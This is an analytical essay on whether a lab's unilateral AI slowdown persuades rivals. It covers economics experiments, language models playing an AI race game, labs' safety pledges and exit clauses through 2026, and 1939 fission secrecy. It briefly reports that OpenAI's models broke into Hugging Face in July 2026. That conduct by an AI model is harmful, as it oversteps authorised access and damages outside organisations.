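A lab that slows down alone delays the field by weeks or months. Its leaders may hope to achieve more by setting an example that leads rivals, governments or the public to change course. Gan's model rules this out because the rivals in it already know how dangerous the race is. Real rivals could learn something from a pause, or their own staff could press them to match it.

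### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes other labs will follow its example, and calls this the "race to the top". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates join because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, he writes. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

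Suppose a safety practice costs a lab 1 unit a year, and a lab without it loses recruits worth 3 units to a lab that has it. The first lab to adopt the practice gains 2 overall, and its rival loses 3. The rival does better by adopting it too, because it then loses only 1. Neither lab now takes recruits from the other, but neither will drop the practice, because that would save 1 and lose 3. Competition for staff has made both labs more careful without any agreement between them.

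This works only if potential recruits can see the practice and the lab gains more from hiring them than it gives up by adopting the practice. Publishing a safety policy might easily meet both conditions. A lab gives up far more in a long halt, which could also put off researchers who want to work on the strongest models. Amodei's argument therefore supports careful practices better than it supports going slowly. Even for practices, whether rivals copy a safety policy matters less than whether they keep it once doing so means giving up a lot.

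Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruits but objects that Anthropic builds ever more capable models to gain this influence, which draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a lab can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. He also has a smaller worry that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

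The objection is weaker if the other labs are already going as fast as they can, because one more competitor cannot make them go faster. But a lab that still uses much of its compute to serve customers could speed up by moving some of that compute to development.

### A pause as an alarm

Some people who want a slowdown hope that a sudden pause by one lab would alarm governments, which could then stop every lab. Companies rarely stop developing their most profitable product unless a lawsuit, a regulator or a scandal forces them to. If a leading lab chose to do so and gave up billions of dollars, people who had dismissed its warnings as marketing would have to reconsider. On this view, it doesn't matter much that rivals would continue at first.

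Others who also fear AI reply that an unexplained pause would only leave people guessing about the reason. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, it said he had not been consistently candid but gave the public little evidence. A lab that wanted its pause to change policy would need to show exactly which safeguards had failed, have outside evaluators confirm it, and ask for a specific law. Sharing that evidence could be difficult if it also helped rivals build the model that caused the alarm. A long halt could also cost the lab the revenue that pays for its safety research.

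Anthropic's six-week delay hardly tests the idea. A company whose shares rise on the news has not visibly sacrificed much.

### When followers learn something from the leader

People might follow a leader because they learn something from the leader's choice, or because they want to return a favour. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated these reasons. They paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham, with a leader and a follower in each pair. Each student could keep 40 pence or give it to a project. Each gift paid both students the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence. The leader always knew the amount in advance. Some followers knew it too, and some saw the leader's choice before making their own. Everyone played 18 rounds with changing partners.

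When the value is 30 pence, a gift costs the giver 10 and earns the other student 30. A follower who doesn't know the value expects 30 on average, so he should keep his 40. But if he sees the leader give, he can rule out a value of 0. He then expects 45, the average of 30 and 60, so he should give too. A leader who foresees this should also give, because two gifts earn him 60.

The students came close to this prediction. The table shows how many of them gave when the value was 30 pence.

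| | Follower doesn't know the value | Follower knows the value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, choice hidden | 15% | 16% |
| Leaders, choice visible | 75% | 27% |
| Followers, leader's choice hidden | 29% | 27% |
| Followers, leader's choice visible | 64% | 9% |

Across all three values, leaders and uninformed followers together gave 50% more when the followers could see the leader's choice. When followers already knew the value, seeing the leader's choice made no significant difference to the total.

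The informed followers did return some favours. When a gift paid each player 30 pence, they matched a leader's gift a third of the time, and they never gave if the leader had not. If the follower did not match the gift, the leader got 30 pence and the follower got 70. On average, leaders who gave got 40 pence, the same as if they had kept their money.

If labs resemble these students, a pause will persuade rivals mainly when they think the pausing lab knows something about the danger that they don't. The lab with the most capable model may be in that position for a few months. But rivals with nearly equal models probably see many of the same problems, which makes them more like the informed followers. Governments and the public know less than any lab, so a warning is more likely to persuade them.

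The experiment also suggests that publishing evidence can discourage others from following. When the project was worth 30 pence, followers gave much more often if they did not know its value, because they could not tell it from a project worth 60. A lab that published exactly what it had found might likewise weaken restraint by reassuring people who had imagined something worse. But the students knew that the leader was informed and had no reason to mislead them, since nobody gained from gifts to a worthless project. A lab that was short of chips would gain from a false alarm that stopped its rivals, so outsiders have good reason to ask a lab for proof.

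### People who give if others give

A rival that already understands the danger might still hold back because others are doing so. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common this attitude is among students in Zurich. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. For each token contributed, the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6 in total.

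The students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. To make the answers count, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and set that student's contribution from the table. They ran the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

- Twenty-two students (50%) contributed more when the others contributed more.
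- Thirteen (about 30%) contributed nothing whatever the others did.
- Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then contributed less as the others contributed more.

The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Economists call people in the largest group *conditional cooperators*. Only four of them matched the others' average contribution exactly, and most of the rest contributed somewhat less.

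Fischbacher and colleagues use this to explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose three members of a group each contribute 90% of what the other members averaged in the previous round, while the fourth contributes nothing. If the three each contribute 10 tokens at first, they each contribute 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then 2.2. If all four started at 10 and followed the 90% rule, their contributions would fall only to 9, 8.1 and 7.3.

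A lab hoping that three rivals will follow its example faces the same problem. If each rival had a 30% chance of being a free-rider, the same as the students in Zurich, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that none of the three was one. The others might show restraint at first, then abandon it when they saw one rival showing none.

### Leaders who are not followed

In Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, one member of a group contributed before the others, who saw the amount. Having a leader raised contributions, especially if the leader could exclude people from the group. It made no significant difference whether one person always led or members took turns. When groups had to appoint a leader themselves, only a minority managed it, although groups with leaders did much better.

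In *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, Rivas and Sutter (2008) reused some of these data and added new kinds of leader. Each member of a four-person group received 25 units a round, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member. The table shows the average contribution over the first 16 rounds.

| Type of leader | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
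| Volunteer who goes first | 15.7 |
| Someone the experimenters make go first | 8.7 |
| Leader who goes first and can reward a follower | 14.2 |
| Leader who goes first and can exclude a follower for a round | 20.8 |
| Leader who goes last | 10.9 |

The experimenters chose the imposed leaders in the same order in which people had volunteered in a matching group. Going first therefore raised contributions only when somebody chose to do it. This is mildly encouraging for a lab that slows down voluntarily. However, most of the volunteer groups had a leader in all 16 rounds, and these groups contributed the most, whereas one short pause is a much weaker example.

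In the groups with volunteer or imposed leaders, the leader contributed roughly three to four units more than the followers. All members received the same amount from the project, so the leader earned that much less each round. Volunteer leaders still earned about 32 units a round by these averages, slightly more than the 31 earned in groups without a leader, because their followers also gave more. Followers of imposed leaders did not give more, and those leaders earned only about 27 units while their followers earned about 31.

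The most effective leaders had a power that a lab lacks, since they could cut someone off from the shared benefit for a round.

Leading by example does not always work, even in laboratory experiments. Yu and Kocher (2020) list several studies that found a clear effect and others that found a weak effect or none. In their own experiment, some group members benefited more than others from the shared good. They conclude that when benefits are unequal, leading by example seems to need support from sanctions or communication, even when the leader volunteers. AI labs also differ in how much they think they would gain from restraint, so this result is discouraging for a lab that leads by example alone.

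### A race game for human players

Public-goods experiments leave out the competition to finish first. From about 2020, The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and colleagues published evolutionary models of an AI race, in which simulated players tend to copy whoever earns more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the basic game. Two developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A developer that chooses unsafe development reaches the prize faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

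Fernández Domingos and Han turned this into the experiment in which people tended to respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
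| Player plays unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These figures come from a market worth 4 per round, which the players divide in proportion to their speed. Safe development has a speed of 1 and costs 1, while unsafe development has a speed of 1.5 and costs nothing. If only one player is safe, the safe player gets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 and the other gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4. A player earns 1.4 more per round by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones, because neither pays for safety.

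The risk from unsafe play comes at the end of the race. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round. The player who has gone further wins 100, or both get 50 if they are level. Only a player who wins or ties can then suffer a setback, which means losing everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

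In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe get 59 each. If the maximum setback risk is 60%, two who always play unsafe can expect only about 27 each. But a player can beat an always-safe rival with a single unsafe move, which carries a setback risk of just 6.7% and gives an expected payoff of about 103. Even with a 90% maximum, the expected payoff is about 99. A player who always plays safe therefore depends heavily on the rival's goodwill, and copying the rival's last move is a sensible defence.

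People chose the unsafe move in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played. Those who began with an unsafe move tended to play somewhat less safely later.

Players were more likely to move safely after a rival had done so, which is the closest this experiment comes to showing that restraint spreads. But the effect may be weaker than the factor of 1.8 found in the main analysis. A preregistered model that allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout gives a factor of only about 1.3, which could be due to chance. The higher figure may partly reflect pairs in which both players were cautious, or both reckless, from the start.

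A player who stays safe against an unsafe rival also falls half a step behind every round. People who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, so a player who starts out safe may soon stop if no rival follows.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play varied much more than one would expect from the overall human average.

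| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A model could match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among the human players. Every game by Claude Opus 5 that they analysed fell into two of these patterns, both of which begin with both players choosing safe moves. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the maximum risk. One player's restraint would therefore influence some models much more than others.

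Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. In games with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it played unsafe in 6% of rounds if its prompt described a cautious executive and 63% if it described a risk-seeking one. The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The larger models may have understood the game better, but sensible-looking moves are weak evidence of that.

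Pham and colleagues reconstructed Fernández Domingos and Han's model of simulated evolution, which gives yet another result. At its main settings, the model predicts 99% unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Human players showed no such drop. A lab that used simulated evolution or language models to forecast how rivals would respond to a pause could be badly misled.

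### From small stakes to large companies

The students in Nottingham earned about £11.50 on average, and the players in the human race game could win a bonus of at most £5. These games don't show that half of all AI companies are conditional cooperators. A student doesn't have to justify giving away 10 pence to anyone, but a chief executive has to justify a costly pause to a board and investors. A lab's staff could be willing to match a rival's restraint even if its investors are not.

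Differences between versions of a game are more likely to carry over to companies than the percentages are. Potters and colleagues changed only what followers knew and saw, so they could tell that information made the leader's example effective. Investors also look to rivals' actions for information, and might accept a pause more readily if a better-informed company had paused first.

Some differences could make labs more cooperative than the students. The experimenters kept players anonymous and mostly prevented them from talking, while the leaders of AI labs know each other and have reputations to protect. The race game also did not include the risk of a shared catastrophe. Unlike these players, a lab that fears its rival's next model has a selfish reason to encourage restraint.

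But the students also had an advantage that a lab lacks, because Rivas and Sutter gave every leader another 25 units at the start of each round, however badly the last one had gone. A lab that holds back and finds that nobody follows may lose the customers and investors it needs to try again. It can reduce this risk by starting with a pause short enough to repeat, but a short pause is also less likely to convince anyone that the lab has seen something alarming.

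## What have AI labs pledged, and did the pledges hold?

People will take a lab's pause more seriously if the lab has kept its earlier promises. Labs have made promises about restraint since 2018. Some are unconditional, while others take effect or lapse depending on what rivals do. In many recent statements, labs have instead asked governments to act and promised little themselves.

The payoff tables suggest that a lab in a prisoner's dilemma gains by breaking either kind of pledge once keeping it requires a large sacrifice. In a stag hunt, a lab can keep a conditional pledge without regret, but it loses if it holds back alone.

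### Promises made before much was at stake

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit with little to sell. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This pledge is unusual among conditional pledges because a rival's success would trigger it, rather than a rival's restraint. It could work well in theory, since a leader whose closest competitor drops out has less need to hurry. OpenAI has never invoked it, and so has given up nothing under it so far. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals count as safety-conscious and how close they are, so outsiders cannot show that the condition has been met. Altman has called Anthropic's approach to policy "fear-based marketing", according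 to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), so OpenAI may not count Anthropic as such a rival, even though it might seem to qualify. No other frontier lab appears to have copied the clause.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no frontier lab agreed to pause. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had registered an AI company, xAI, two weeks earlier. Anthropic released Claude 2 that July, and Google released Gemini in December.

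Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the letter asked, without agreeing to it, because of its own schedule. The letter's signatories could not have told whether OpenAI was showing restraint or just following that schedule.

That July, OpenAI pledged unconditionally to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its new team for controlling superintelligent AI, co-led by Jan Leike, over four years. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders had no way to check how OpenAI divided its chips, so the public learned of the failure only because people left the company and talked.

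### The safety policies and their exits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter security and safeguards required at higher levels. If Anthropic became able to build more advanced models before it could meet the requirements for them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The pledge did not depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic allowed for an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

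Rivals soon published similar policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The spread of these policies is probably the best evidence for Amodei's race to the top, but a company gives up very little by writing one until a model reaches one of its thresholds.

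All three labs then added exits that depended on what others did:

- In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because the risk added by Anthropic would then be small.
- In February 2025 Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
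- In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

These clauses let one careless lab free all the others from their pledges. Suppose each of four labs has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 34%, and the others could then relax their own safeguards.

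Anthropic's reason for its exit is sound for misuse, where the risk depends mostly on the least careful lab. It is a poor reason for loss of control if each lab adds its own risk. A single exit clause covering both risks therefore gives up too much restraint.

Anthropic's policy was tested in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. It released the model with the stricter safeguards of the policy's next level. Because those safeguards were ready, it did not have to pause. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal the model.

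In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. According to TIME, the new version of its policy would have Anthropic delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that stopping model training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy includes a weakest-link argument that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

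The original pledge had lasted two years and five months without causing a pause. Anthropic's defenders can argue that it changed the policy openly and replaced a promise it might not have kept with ones it could keep, including regular public reports on the risks from its models. Chris Painter of METR saw some merit in the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises so gradually that no single moment causes alarm. The change shows rivals that Anthropic can rewrite its own policy when competition gets harder, which is exactly when they would want to rely on it.

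### Asking for a brake

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years. Anthropic favoured a joint, verified pause and argued that one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less. Its offer to take part, which Fudan University describes as vague, was at most a conditional pledge. Anthropic gave up nothing by making it, and no rival took it up. Five days after publishing the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

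Critics noticed that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the report, shortly after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the company of seeking government protection for its position. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether the company wanted to freeze the field while it was ahead or slow its competitors to make room for itself. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, called the report a "bait and switch" because its main evidence concerned coding tools that people still supervised.

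Amodei has answered this kind of criticism by saying that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, "even when this gets us accused of hype". That is a fair reply to the charge that the company invented its concern for the share sale. It is a weaker reply to Mueller, since a company can believe in a danger and also profit from how others respond to it.

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

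Support was uneven. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The Google figure seems to be based on only part of the company's workforce. Many signatories were senior, so the shares understate the letter's weight inside the labs. Musk's company, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

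Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, complained that the letter's wording hid the danger. "Address emerging risks" could mean fixing a few security breaches or preventing human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it had to be to get so many signatures. The letter is also impossible to enforce because it is too vague to contain a commitment that a signatory or company could break.

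### OpenAI's threshold comes due

OpenAI's framework defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts told Fortune that the company might have reached this level, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

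On 7 August OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level. It said it would suspend work on Astra that lacked stronger security controls, according to Cailianshe's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI gave the break-in and the Astra results as its reasons for concern in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

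This is the clearest case of a lab stopping work because of a threshold it had written down in advance, and it was expensive. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Altman expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next one. Investors were already unhappy. OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning more.

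How fully OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of such a model. It stopped only the work that lacked the new controls, resumed some of it after two weeks, and has since released Astra. Outsiders had to trust its judgement that the controls were good enough. Liu quotes a suspicion voiced online that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, an excuse nobody outside the company could disprove.

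OpenAI gave reasons that concerned its own models, not its competitors' actions. No other lab immediately followed with a matching pause, and the closest equivalent was Anthropic's delay three months later.

### September: agreement in nine hours

By 11 September Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next morning. His plan had three steps, and he made a firm promise only about the first:

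- Outside evaluators would get continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

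The first step is an unconditional pledge, the second depends on what rivals do, and the third is a request to governments. Only the second and third would slow anyone down much.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path but that the details needed working through. None of the replies included a date, a speed or an amount of compute. Altman did make one concrete promise, that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post in which he made it.

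Both companies acted on that promise. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. A rival had matched an unconditional pledge in about two months. Hosting evaluators takes some staff time and risks embarrassment, a far smaller burden than a long pause. But evaluators make other pledges easier to check, because people outside management can see whether a training run has stopped.

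Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision could be a real sacrifice, but safety could also be a convenient explanation for it, given the losses investors had just seen.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He ignores what a lab would lose by slowing down alone, but his challenge is a reasonable test of the labs' sincerity, which they could partly pass by making a substantial sacrifice.

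On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and leaves room for later legislation, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding".

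The Accord brought in Musk's company, which had not joined the July letter. All six companies made the same promises at once, so none had to go first. The promises covered supervision but did not limit the speed of development, and outsiders could not check them until auditors were in place. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, so the promises had not yet been properly tested.

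### Anthropic's delay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was adopting the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period unilaterally. The delay would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists further measures:

- More than 100 technical staff would move from teams that advance the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.
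- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of one model until it had done more testing.

The staff transfer is the hardest measure for Anthropic to make up for later. A hundred people are only about 2% of the workforce in the LinkedIn count, but a much larger share of those who build frontier models. The pause in releases most directly reduces sales. The delay itself seems a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, since Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, and it is much shorter than the one he wants written into law.

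Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably produce a whistleblower. METR's staff inside the company might notice too. Lotz points out that Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier. Critics can see the essay as publicity for a newly public company, but the listing also makes lying riskier, because investors can sue over false statements.

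Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes proposals for these limits and for shared safety standards, but mentions no matching delay or waiting period. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically implied that Altman was in a position to act on his concern.

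Earlier that month Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should put off training models unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). The remark was about developers in general and binds nobody, but it would be a stronger pledge than anything in Amodei's essay if OpenAI adopted it as a rule for itself.

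However, OpenAI had arguably held back first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley says that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay put it at less of a disadvantage than it would have against a rival at full speed, and the delay may have been less unilateral than it looked.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is weaker than the similar one Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February, which relied on tests and written requirements that outsiders could at least argue about. Whether Anthropic stops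 would now depend on what its leaders believe, and they will be under great pressure to keep believing that AI can be built safely.

### Which kind of pledge has held?

| Pledge | Kind | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: assist a safer rival (2018) | Conditional | Never invoked |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its compute for one safety team (2023) | Unconditional | Broken |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Unconditional, later with an exit | Never caused a pause; dropped in 2026 |
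| OpenAI: pause at critical risk (2023) | Unconditional, later with an exit | Partly kept |
| Anthropic: joint, verified pause (June 2026) | Conditional | No rival took it up |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Unconditional | Kept, and matched by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: delay and waiting period (November 2026) | Unconditional | In progress; not matched |

The unconditional pledges have a mixed record that roughly matches what the payoff tables predict. Labs have kept the pledges that were short or required little of them. The broken pledge would have taken a fifth of a lab's chips, and the abandoned one could have stopped a lab until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI's pause in August is the main exception, since the company went through with it despite the sacrifice. But its own models had already attacked another company, so it may have had strong reasons to stop even without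 a written policy.

No lab has ever had to keep a conditional promise to slow down, so the fact that none has broken one is weak evidence that such promises are reliable. The offers are too vague to require a lab to act. "Alongside other leading labs" does not specify which labs, how much slower or for how long, so a lab can always conclude that the others have not done enough. In a testable version, Anthropic might promise to start its next large training run no earlier than March if OpenAI and Google publicly promise the same and let evaluators confirm it. Nobody has made an offer like that, perhaps partly because of competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust among the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown.

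The safety policies also contain conditional exit clauses, which specify what a rival must do for a lab to relax its safeguards. Labs have found these clauses easier to write than pledges to slow down if a rival takes a specified step, which they have never made.

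## What happened when other research fields tried to hold back?

By the end of March 1939, physicists in New York had found that a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits, so one split might set off others in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. On 31 March, they cabled a rival team in Paris that they had asked their journal to delay printing the result, and asked whether the Paris team would delay its own papers too. This was a more specific offer of restraint than any AI lab has made since. The Paris team refused about a week later.

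Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous work several times since then, mostly in biology. Some attempts worked much better than others. The attempts differed in how many groups could do the work, how well each group could see what the others were doing, and how much the groups lost by stopping.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

The offer came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how close he came to succeeding. Only two groups were then doing experiments of this kind, one at Columbia University and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a team in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted a bomb was possible.

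Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He also expected somebody else to publish, in which case his team would lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Szilard had given him little reason to think otherwise. In his first letter, in February, Szilard had promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and for weeks no cable came. Two days after Szilard wrote, Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, told Joliot in a letter that he thought every nuclear laboratory was studying fission. Fermi did not mention secrecy. Then a news release wrongly implied that the Washington team had already announced the discovery. Although the French needed to trust only one other group, they believed they had to trust dozens.

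Szilard wanted Columbia to keep its results secret even though Joliot had not agreed to do the same. He argued that Joliot would have to agree, because Columbia could read the French results while the French could not read Columbia's. Columbia gave up on secrecy before anyone could find out whether he was right. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

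A second attempt succeeded a year later. In June 1940, with France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists circulated the sensitive ones privately. Breit said he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit for being first. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

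Secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but could never obtain enough of it.

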